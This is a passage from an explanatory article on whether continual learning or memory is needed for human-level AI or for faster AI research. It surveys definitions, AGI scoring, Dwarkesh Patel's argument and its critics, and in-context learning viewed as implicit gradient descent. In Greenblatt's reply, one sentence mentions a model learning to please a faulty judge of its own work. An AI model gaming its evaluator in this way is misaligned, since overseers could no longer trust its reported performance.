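# Is continual learning or memory necessary for human-level AI or for much faster AI research?

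## What continual learning means and what the dispute is about

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its developer has released it. People do this routinely. A new employee who learns in March how the firm lays out its accounts still knows it in June, and by then has picked up many other things that nobody wrote down. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this weakly or not at all, and so do the agents that developers build from them (programs in which a language model works through a task by running software tools). Some researchers think that no AI will match people across cognitive work until this changes. Others expect long inputs, written notes and regular retraining to make up for most of this weakness, or expect AI to speed up AI research a great deal before anyone fixes it. They disagree partly about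 the facts and partly about what the terms mean.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights after every batch to make its predictions slightly better. Most of the model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. Later stages train it to follow instructions and work through problems.

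An important later stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. A program grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method needs automatic grading and many attempts, and much of what people learn at work allows neither. For example, no program can reliably grade a research plan when it is first written.

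After training, a model's weights stop changing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version (trains it some more), evaluates that version and deploys it. Because training and deployment are separate, the model does not learn while users are talking to it. What users teach it can affect the weights only if the company chooses to train a later version on it.

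During use, the model has a context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. The window holds the request, the conversation so far, any documents and the output of any tools. As the model processes this input, it builds an internal representation of it, the KV cache, which it uses to produce each new token. A model can improve at a task from the context alone, which is called in-context learning. Given a few worked examples of an invented cipher, it may encode the next message correctly even though its weights have not changed. In-context learning can be quite powerful within a session.

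What a model learns in its context window is lost when the session ends. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window, so a model that has spent six hours finding out why a program crashes on one particular machine must find it out again unless the discovery was saved to a file. External memory is meant to prevent this loss. It consists of notes, files or databases outside the model that the model can write to and later read. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its context, controls what is saved and loaded. Many coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. In retrieval-augmented generation, the harness searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context. In both cases the weights don't change, and the model reads its own notes much as it would read anyone else's.

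### Broad and narrow meanings

In the broad sense, continual learning means lasting updates to an AI system during deployment that improve its later work. The updates can be to its weights, context, stored notes or surrounding software. Whether a system does this at all is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it does so varies with how constantly it updates, how sample-efficiently it gains new knowledge and abilities, and how little of its earlier learning it overwrites. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets from each example or attempt. A person may learn from one mistake what a model needs thousands of trials to learn in training.

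A "lasting" update needs to last only as long as it is useful, so a context that stayed coherent through a project of several months would count even if it were erased at the end. Learning can also "overwrite" some earlier knowledge and still count. Someone who has lost their school French is still generally intelligent, so humans would fail a standard that allowed no forgetting.

Continual learning used to have a narrower meaning. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the classical field centred on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses existing abilities when it trains on something new, and on the trade-off between staying stable and staying able to learn. Researchers now apply the term to the whole life of a model, from repeated rounds of training before release to what happens in use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, keeps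 one definition for neural networks and adds another for agents built on language models. Under the second definition, an update rule uses the record of the agent's actions and the feedback it received to change the persistent state of the harness, the model's parameters, or both.

Other writers reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights, or nearly do. The blog post *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI* grants that retrieval and careful context management can create an illusion of memory, but points out that information disappears once the context overflows. Its example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week shows that such a robot needs a memory, but the memory doesn't have to be in the weights, since a watering log would do. The case for weights is stronger for skill and judgement, which are harder to put in a log.

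*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues the opposite, that an agent can balance stability against new learning without continuously updating its weights. It concedes that unmanaged memory stores fill up with noise and that old lessons can do harm when tasks change. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes combining memory with weight updates, so that an agent learns quickly through its context and long-term store and updates its weights only occasionally. The findings of *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest one way the two approaches could help each other: reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can refine how an agent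 uses its retained experience.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) has a convenient classification of these usages. In it, a system is "frozen" if nothing carries over even from one turn of a conversation to the next, and there are three levels above that.

| Level | What adapts | How long the change lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
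| In-context (CL1) | The context window | Until the session ends | A long chat; an agent's run of tool calls |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store | Across sessions | ChatGPT's memory feature; skill files; retrieval |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The system's own parameters | Across sessions | Updates to the weights; changes to the agent's architecture |

Under this scheme, some form of continual learning is already widely used, and only the parameter-based level is still mainly in research. The levels don't exactly match the other definitions. In-context learning meets the "lasting" condition only if the session lasts as long as the work. The parameter-based level is slightly broader than weight-based continual learning, because Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to how an agent's components fit together.

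They leave out one-off fine-tuning by users and the release of new versions because they consider neither to be continuous or autonomous. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) similarly distinguishes a continual learner, which never stops searching for a better way to act, from periodic retraining, which treats deployment as a series of separate problems, each with an end. A company that retrained its model every month on the previous month's work would not have a continual learner by either account, but the model would still be learning from experience, with a delay. If that is good enough, continual learning in the strict sense is not necessary.

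This literature often compares AI memory with human memory, and the comparison helps up to a point. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, corresponds roughly to the context window; *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, compares it to both the window and the network's attention layers. Episodic memory, the recall of particular events, resembles a store of past sessions that the harness can search. Semantic memory (general facts) and procedural memory (how to do things) are mostly in the weights, though a file can hold some of either. The largest difference is that human brains automatically turn repeated episodes into general knowledge and habit, while in a released model nothing moves from the notes to the weights unless a developer builds that step.

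### Three senses of "necessary"

Continual learning could be necessary by definition, if "human-level AI" is defined to include it. It could be necessary in practice, if systems without it cannot do the work. Or it could be necessary for doing the work at an acceptable cost, if systems without it need expensive workarounds, such as rereading a vast file before every task or having engineers build a separate training course for every job. The answer can depend on which sense is meant, since a system might do every office job but fail a definition that requires memory, or satisfy everybody's definition but be too expensive to use.

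All three are also different from "useful". Hardly anyone denies that a model would be better if it could learn on the job, but the plentiful evidence for this doesn't show that the ability is necessary.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of making continual learning or memory necessary by definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It derives ten domains from the theory and gives each a weight of 10%, so that a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

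| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

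Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both of these OpenAI models scored zero. A system that scores zero there can reach at most 90% overall, so long-term memory storage is necessary for AGI by definition. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, set a slightly lower threshold for AGI, a score above 95%, but reaching it would still take more than half of the storage points. Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, but they think this one needs a breakthrough, perhaps durable changes to the weights.

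The storage tests must take place in a new session, after the one in which the system met the information, and with external tools switched off. Eight of the ten points are for recall, typically of things like a person's hobby, the plot of a 3,000-word story or a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Given a list of 10 to 20 words, the system should recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names should be correct. The other two points are closer to learning on the job. One is for applying a user's stated preferences unprompted a week later, and the other is for carrying out a procedure that somebody taught the system earlier. None of the ten points measures whether the system has improved at a profession such as accounting or science.

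The rules also don't strictly require changes to the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another, and they suggest that a real solution might be a small add-on set of weights that adjusts continually. But the only external tool named in the storage rule is internet search, so it is not obvious whether a memory feature built into the product would count as a tool or as part of the system under test. A system with excellent notes gets zero if the feature counts as a tool, but might get most of the points if it counts as part of the system. The definition therefore requires lasting memory but leaves it somewhat unclear what kind.

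The total also depends on how the domain scores are averaged. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information across sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, addresses a similar worry with a formula that raises each domain score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, strong domains make up less for weak ones. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (Fourati's figure, a point above the published total), 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 0% at *p* = −1, the harmonic mean. Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1, it gets 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

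Fourati also scores a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that reaches 30% in memory storage and matches GPT-5 in everything else. Its combined score rises substantially because the formula rewards improvement in the weakest domain, so the increase is not evidence of what such a system could do. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with 90% overall and zero on storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

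These scores are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results for only the two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original table. The zero therefore applies only to two models tested under one set of rules, and later systems might do better.

A definition based on work output leaves open whether AGI needs memory. According to the Guardian article *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system able to do a human's job. That definition doesn't mention memory, so a system with fixed weights and a good way to store and look up information would qualify if it did the job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nonetheless listed the ability to "continuously learn" after launch among the important things GPT-5 lacked. Under this definition,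 his remark is a prediction about what the work will require, and it could be wrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar prediction when he argues that an AI that cannot learn on the job cannot replace most employees.

### The claims to test

The first claim is that AI cannot match people across most cognitive work without continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues settle this by definition, so the version worth testing is whether AI can do the work without continual learning. The answer depends on what "continual learning" means. In the broad sense, an agent qualifies if it keeps a notes file that improves its later work. The claim may then be trivial, because it is hard to picture a useful long-term worker with no records. If the term means learning by updating weights, the claim is much stronger, and one system that did the work with fixed weights would refute it.

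A separate claim is that continual learning or memory is necessary for much faster AI research, meaning AI progress several times faster than people would make without AI help. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and they say that such types of AI may arrive before or after AGI. AI research may need continual learning less than human-level AI does, because it is only one part of cognitive work, much of it happens in code, where automatic checks are available, and the companies doing it can retrain their models on their own projects. On the other hand, human researchers seem to need years of practice to develop good judgement about what to try, and it isn't clear how an agent would get this without learning from its own work. Heavily automated research might also produce continual learning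 without having needed it first, since finding better ways for AI systems to learn is itself AI research.

The last claim is that even a limited form of continual learning could raise capabilities in ways that are hard to predict, whether or not it is necessary. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that learning can be separate for each user or pooled in a single model. A company may run many copies of one model, and with pooled learning, a lesson from one copy could reach all of them. The possible problems they list include improvement in one ability spilling over into others that seem unrelated, and abilities degrading over many sessions. Evidence for this claim would have to show that the gains are large and that tests before deployment did not predict them. Large gains that followed a trend already forecast would not be enough.

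## The argument that human-level work requires learning on the job

The best-known case for thinking that AI needs continual learning to do people's jobs comes from Dwarkesh Patel. He first made it in June, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and he extended it in December 2025 and June 2026. In outline it goes like this:

1. Most jobs depend on knowledge that is specific to the workplace, and much of this knowledge is tacit (people have it without ever having written it down).
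2. People pick it up through feedback and practice.
3. A released language model cannot do this.
4. Therefore a released model cannot replace most workers, however capable it is on its first day.

Patel doesn't number his premises, but it is useful to separate them because his critics attack different ones.

### Teaching by written instructions

By June 2025 Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his podcast. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so models should be good at them, but he rated the models five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve. He could adjust the instructions, but he couldn't give a model general feedback that it would act on from then on. His human editors had become extremely good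 by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, without anyone having to design a training course for each part of their work.

Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has also never played. No student learns to play from the notes, however much they improve. Patel thinks users are in this teacher's position, because every session starts with the same model and all they can do is improve the prompt.

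Playing an instrument is an extreme example of a skill that is hard to put into words, and much office knowledge is easier to write down. A language model also starts with far more relevant skill than a child picking up a saxophone for the first time, so written notes might help it more. The analogy makes it plausible that there is a limit to what written instructions can teach, but it doesn't show how many jobs require more than that.

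Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. By the end of the session, this understanding of his style was lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises long sessions to preserve what matters, but Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work is text. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

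Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments in which models rehearse particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since a new employee doesn't need a special training phase for every program they might one day open. If models won't soon learn this way, he argued, then AGI isn't close. By AGI he means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

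One reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for the rest of the job. His example is a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be different, and building a training pipeline for each task isn't worthwhile.

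The macrophage example is better than the dilemma. Heavy spending on practice environments shows that companies don't yet have a model that learns like a person, but they might pay for the environments to earn money until they do. Practice on enough different tasks might also make a model good at learning new ones, in which case the practice would not be pointless. Patel takes this possibility seriously in his next essay.

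### Work that nobody can replay

In June 2026 Patel added a premise about training in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Models had improved much more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software and websites as a person would) than at coding and mathematics. This happened even though computer use is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered. Patel mentions some familiar explanations, including a shortage of good visual training data, but he thinks people underrate another, which is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. In a grindable domain, a model can make a great many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can restart from the same point.

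Coding is like this. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work on each. But a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Companies can build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other common applications to practise on, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI can write faithful imitations by itself. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, similarly wrote in November 2025 that for a model to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

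Patel worries about work that nobody can build a simulator for, such as starting a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election. A training procedure can compare a thousand attempts at a coding task, but a lawyer who wins a trial after eighteen months can't rerun it without one witness to see whether that witness mattered. By the next case, the judge, the facts and perhaps the law have changed. Reinforcement learning researchers already regard settings that never reset and keep changing as an open problem.

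So a system has to learn a lot from each real attempt to become good at this kind of work. Patel suggests that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people, presumably a rough figure. The addition changes his argument quite a bit. In 2025 his main complaint was that models forget what they learned. Lasting memory would not meet his 2026 objection, because a model that remembered its one court case perfectly could still draw the wrong lesson from it.

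He also offers a good argument for his opponents' view. The developer trains the model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so inefficient training may not matter much. How quickly the finished model learns within a session matters more, and this has been improving. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become a net benefit. If six months of experience fitted into the context window, the model might learn the job there without any change to its weights.

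Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training on replayable tasks generalises this far. He asks whether such a model, dropped into Texas politics in 1948, would give better advice about winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson had. He doubts it, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this. Amodei's remark concerns a mismatch in context length, so it is weak evidence about whether office tasks prepare a model to run a company.

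The examples also set a high standard, since Johnson and Elon Musk, whom Patel mentions too, were exceptional. Even they did not get good by fighting hundreds of Senate races or founding hundreds of rocket companies. They must have relied heavily on other experience, as AI companies hope their models will. Most jobs also give feedback more often than elections do. The premise seems right for work with slow, unrepeatable results, but such work makes up a smaller part of the economy than work that depends on local knowledge.

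### Lasting memory or a different way of learning

Several prominent researchers agree with Patel that current AI is missing something, though they don't all name the same thing. Karpathy comes closest to naming memory. In *AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that an agent should be like an employee or intern, and that current agents fall short because you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it. He also lists other gaps, including too little intelligence and poor computer use, so he wouldn't expect memory alone to make an agent a good employee.

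Karpathy is also wary of copying how animals learn. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built in the ability, not because it learned by trial and error. Karpathy regards the first stage of a language model's training as a crude substitute for evolution. He also suspects that models contain too much knowledge, and would like to remove much of it while keeping a "cognitive core" that can reason and solve problems. Such a core would presumably need good ways to look things up, but that is different from needing a model that never forgets.

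Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further in November 2025, when he told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, if AGI means a finished mind that can already do everything. He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they rely on continual learning to acquire. He would aim to build something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, then send it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In this view, the ability to learn a job is part of what superintelligence means, so continual learning is necessary partly by definition.

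Sutskever, however, thinks models lack the ability to generalise as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn of the wheel. Sutskever attributes this to an internal sense of how well things are going, which he compares to a value function, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates how promising a situation is. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them, so nobody else can test them yet.

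Self-driving cars suggest that models need more than access to experience. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Waymo's system has travelled more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, and it gains more with every trip. That is hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, while Florida requires a learner to log 50 supervised hours. Waymo's system gets plenty of experience from deployment but still learns far less from each mile than a teenager does.

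Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, emphasizes continual learning most strongly. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that all learning is continual and that it is odd for the field to need a special term for it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that an agent's knowledge is always approximate, so the agent has to keep updating it. For the same reason, they think training on synthetic data is a big mistake.

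If the hypothesis is right, imitation offices and websites will always leave something out, which supports Patel's argument. But the hypothesis doesn't determine how often an agent must update. Retraining might keep up with tax rules, which change every year, and a database query can supply a warehouse's stock levels, which change every minute. The hypothesis rules out a system that never takes in anything new, but hardly anyone is proposing one. A trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and stays coherent on 20 watts of power is still a goal for Sutton and Javed's company.

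In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) agree that deployed models learn essentially nothing. They argue that AI companies have outsourced learning to people. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to switch between them, whereas a child does all of this for itself. A toddler with a new toy may try it at random, watch another child play with it or listen to an adult's explanation.

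The proposed architecture has three main parts. System A learns by observation, building a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting and observing the results. Trial and error alone takes a great many attempts, but System B can use System A's predictions to plan without trying everything. Passive observation gives no control over what data arrives, but System B can find informative cases for System A to learn from. System M, the controller, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and decides when to observe, act, plan or replay earlier experiences from an episodic memory. Lasting memory is therefore only one component of the design.

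Dupoux and colleagues also explain why a larger training set might not be enough. Real situations always include rare cases that the training data lacked, and the world keeps changing. Fine-tuning helps, but people have to organise it, and nothing guarantees that a model not built for adaptation will adapt well. These are good reasons to want autonomous learning, but they don't show that fine-tuning run by people would fail. Frequent fine-tuning is clumsy but could be good enough for many jobs. Dupoux and colleagues describe their design as a blueprint that needs substantial further work.

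### What repeated attempts show

In a discussion of 2025 measurements in which models' success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer, the pseudonymous writer Gwern observes that people's success rates don't seem to fall the same way. Someone who can't do a task in four hours may well do it in forty-eight. A person who keeps failing at a particular step early on will often succeed at it nearly every time after some practice, even with many other experiences in between. Gwern attributes the difference to models' frozen weights, which leave them searching for a solution without getting better at searching. He would expect a model whose weights updated during the task to show a more gradual, human-like decline.

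One objection is that this has little to do with whether learning is continual, because all of the improvement Gwern describes happens within one task. If the record of earlier failures is still in the model's context and the model repeats them anyway, the problem is that it learns too little from what it has already seen, not that it lacks storage. Developers could address this by putting the lesson into the weights, for example, or by training a model that makes better use of its context.

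There is some evidence for the second way. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that OpenAI's o1 failed by repeating unsuccessful actions about a sixth as often as an earlier version of GPT-4, although both had fixed weights. The task length at which success collapses has also kept increasing, but at the time of the discussion each new model's success rate still fell off in much the same way. Gwern's observation therefore supports the view that models learn poorly from their own attempts, but it doesn't establish that they must store what they learn in their weights.

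### How Patel's premises fare against the replies

Few of Patel's critics deny that jobs depend on local knowledge, and this premise holds with a qualification. Patel says it is impossible to automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills, but one podcast and one biology laboratory are too few examples to support a claim that broad. He also points out that an AI employee could read a company's entire Slack and shared files within minutes, so at least some local knowledge is already in text that a model can use. The premise is most convincing for knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as what a particular editor finds dull, but it isn't clear how much most jobs depend on such knowledge.

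In a reply to the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also accepts the premise that people learn through feedback and practice. He guesses that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and then updating efficiently on it, with the brain doing something similar to reinforcement learning. A colleague may tell them how it went, or they may judge for themselves.

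This leads him to reject the premise that models can't learn in the same way. Patel had argued that reinforcement learning isn't a deliberate, adaptive process like human learning. Greenblatt thinks it could be, if the AI learned from both outside feedback and its own judgement of the results. In his view models are worse than people at two things:

- **Self-verification.** A model has to judge correctly whether it did well, and the judgement has to stay reliable while training pushes the model to score highly on it. Otherwise it learns to please a faulty judge.
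- **Sample efficiency.** A model has to get more out of each update, for example by working out what caused a success. This matters most when outside feedback is rare.

He regards both as differences of degree, and both were improving. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the process itself. Nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

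Greenblatt is probably right that there is no barrier in principle, so Patel's premise is false if "cannot" means "never could". But a difference of degree can still matter in practice. If a job provides twenty useful pieces of feedback a year, a learner that needs thousands will not master it in time, even if its method is similar to a person's. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how quickly these gaps close, and it remains fairly strong for work that nobody can replay.

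He also wrote that, in mid-2025, most useful tasks exposed some other weakness before poor learning on the job became the limit. Agents doing software engineering on their own couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or acted badly, and more experience of the workplace wouldn't have fixed that. Later models have passed this mark with fixed weights. But as those other weaknesses shrink, poor learning on the job could become the main limit on more tasks, so this point weakens Patel's 2025 diagnosis more than his overall argument.

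Greenblatt also doubts that AI must learn as efficiently as the best humans before it can do very advanced work. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ computing operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people for a similar amount of computing would become vastly superhuman almost immediately with the available hardware. He expects developers to get very high performance earlier by less elegant means, such as building many practice environments and training on far more data than any person sees.

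Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replies instead that AI systems will certainly learn continually, but not as people do. Models already pick up subtle context quickly, and he expects better reasoning and information retrieval to produce systems that appear to learn on the job. The blog post *do we need models to be continuous learners?* calls this his Boeing 747 perspective. An aircraft flies without flapping its wings, and an AI system might likewise improve at a job without changing its weights.

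The comparison with aircraft shows that a different mechanism can be good enough, but someone still has to build one that works. Patel's case gives some reason for optimism. The model that helped with his essay improved after he showed it a rewritten paragraph, but it lost that improvement when the session ended. It seems saving such corrections and loading them at the start of the next session could prevent this loss, though this may not work for a skill that takes months of practice.

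As a reader of Interconnects noted, Patel is talking about changes to the weights, while what Lambert calls memory is closer to learning from context. Lambert's system would still be a continual learner in the broad sense, so he denies only that human-like learning is necessary, not that some lasting improvement is.

Patel's conclusion that a model must learn on the job to replace most workers also depends on how firms divide the work. He rejects the idea that AI is already good enough and businesses are just slow to adopt it. Skilled immigrants fit into new firms quickly, he says, and companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that matched their staff. The low spending on AI is a reason to think that models in late 2025 lacked something important, but it doesn't show that the missing thing was continual learning. Firms might also reorganize jobs so that people keep the parts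 that depend on local knowledge and AI does the rest. This could automate a great deal of work without replacing workers one for one, although an AI that needed jobs to be reorganized in this way would not yet be human-level in Patel's sense.

The words "however capable" are too strong. A model that could learn a workplace from its documents, its colleagues' corrections and its own notes would be doing what Patel says is needed without changing its weights. The conclusion is much harder to avoid for work such as running a firm, where the system must learn from a few real outcomes and still remember the lesson when a similar decision comes up months later. That requires either memory that persists between sessions or a single session that lasts as long as the work. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel wants the lesson in the weights because a context can't keep growing forever and because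 compressing experience helps people generalise from it. Both reasons are claims about how well the alternatives work, and neither follows from the fact that jobs require learning.

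## Learning within a long context window

The simplest alternative to changing the weights is to keep everything the system has seen in its context window. Patel grants that this might be enough for learning a job. It would take a lot of memory, but is more practical than it sounds. It is less clear whether a model with fixed weights can learn as much from a long record as a person learns from doing the work.

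### How attention can act like a change to the weights

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, many of which use attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The key acts as a label, the value holds information that may be useful for later tokens, and the query is used to find relevant earlier tokens. The layer scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the newest token's query. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the layer adds up the values, weighted by those shares. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

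If the context contains worked examples, this procedure can do the same arithmetic as a step of training. For a simple case, linear regression, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that the two can be equivalent. In linear regression, a learner sees pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and looks for a matrix *W* such that *Wx* is close to *y*. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly changes *W* in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With *N* examples and a step size η, one step changes *W* by

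ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for a new input *x* after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer without softmax computes the same sum if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs (suitably scaled), and the query is the new input.

Suppose the context shows that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and the question is what goes with 3. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 moves *W* from 0 to 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives scores of 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by the matching output and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.4/2 = 0.2 gives 6. The layer gives the same answer as the training step without changing its own weights.

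To test whether trained models do what the proof shows attention can do, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on a stream of random regression problems, typically with ten examples each. Training produced nearly the same solution as the proof. The layer's predictions closely matched those of one gradient descent step, even for inputs on a different scale from the training data. Networks with several layers matched several steps, and could do better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error surface.

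The proof leaves out softmax and applies to problems much simpler than language. The researchers expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) also criticizes the omission of softmax and partly addresses it by showing that the output of one softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a separate, trained model.

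*Learning without training* (2025) has a more general result. Call the attention output for a token *a* when there is no context, and *a* + *d* when there is. The next part of the network multiplies this by a weight matrix *W*. Multiplying *a* + *d* by *W* gives exactly the same result as multiplying *a* by

W + (Wd) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The context has exactly the same effect as adding a simple (rank-1) matrix to the weights. But this is partly just another way of writing the same computation, since even a useless or misleading context can be written as a weight update. The update also differs for each token, whereas training makes one change that applies to everything afterwards.

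Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, concluded from this line of work in February 2026 that in-context learning is almost all that AI needs. People usually describe the KV cache as a memory that the model searches by content. Hammond suggests also thinking of it as a set of fast weights, which change with every token while the trained weights stay fixed, so the model behaves as if it had been updated.

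This is a helpful way to think about the cache, but unlike weights, the cache entries for earlier tokens never change in a standard transformer. A model that detects on page 300 that it misread page 10 can't revise its representation of page 10. It can only add new tokens that correct the mistake, and it must attend to them every time it uses page 10. Over a project of several months, a system might accumulate many such corrections.

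### How much experience fits in a window

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much work experience a context window could hold. The amount depends heavily on the format. Recording a computer screen at two images a second, with 250 tokens per image, takes 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a window of 1 million tokens, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025, would be full after about half an hour. Ten million tokens would hold almost six hours, and 10 billion would hold about eight months of continuous recording, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour work weeks.

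Text is far more compact. Epoch AI imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Rounding up to 100,000 tokens a day gives about 35 million a year, only 35 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window.

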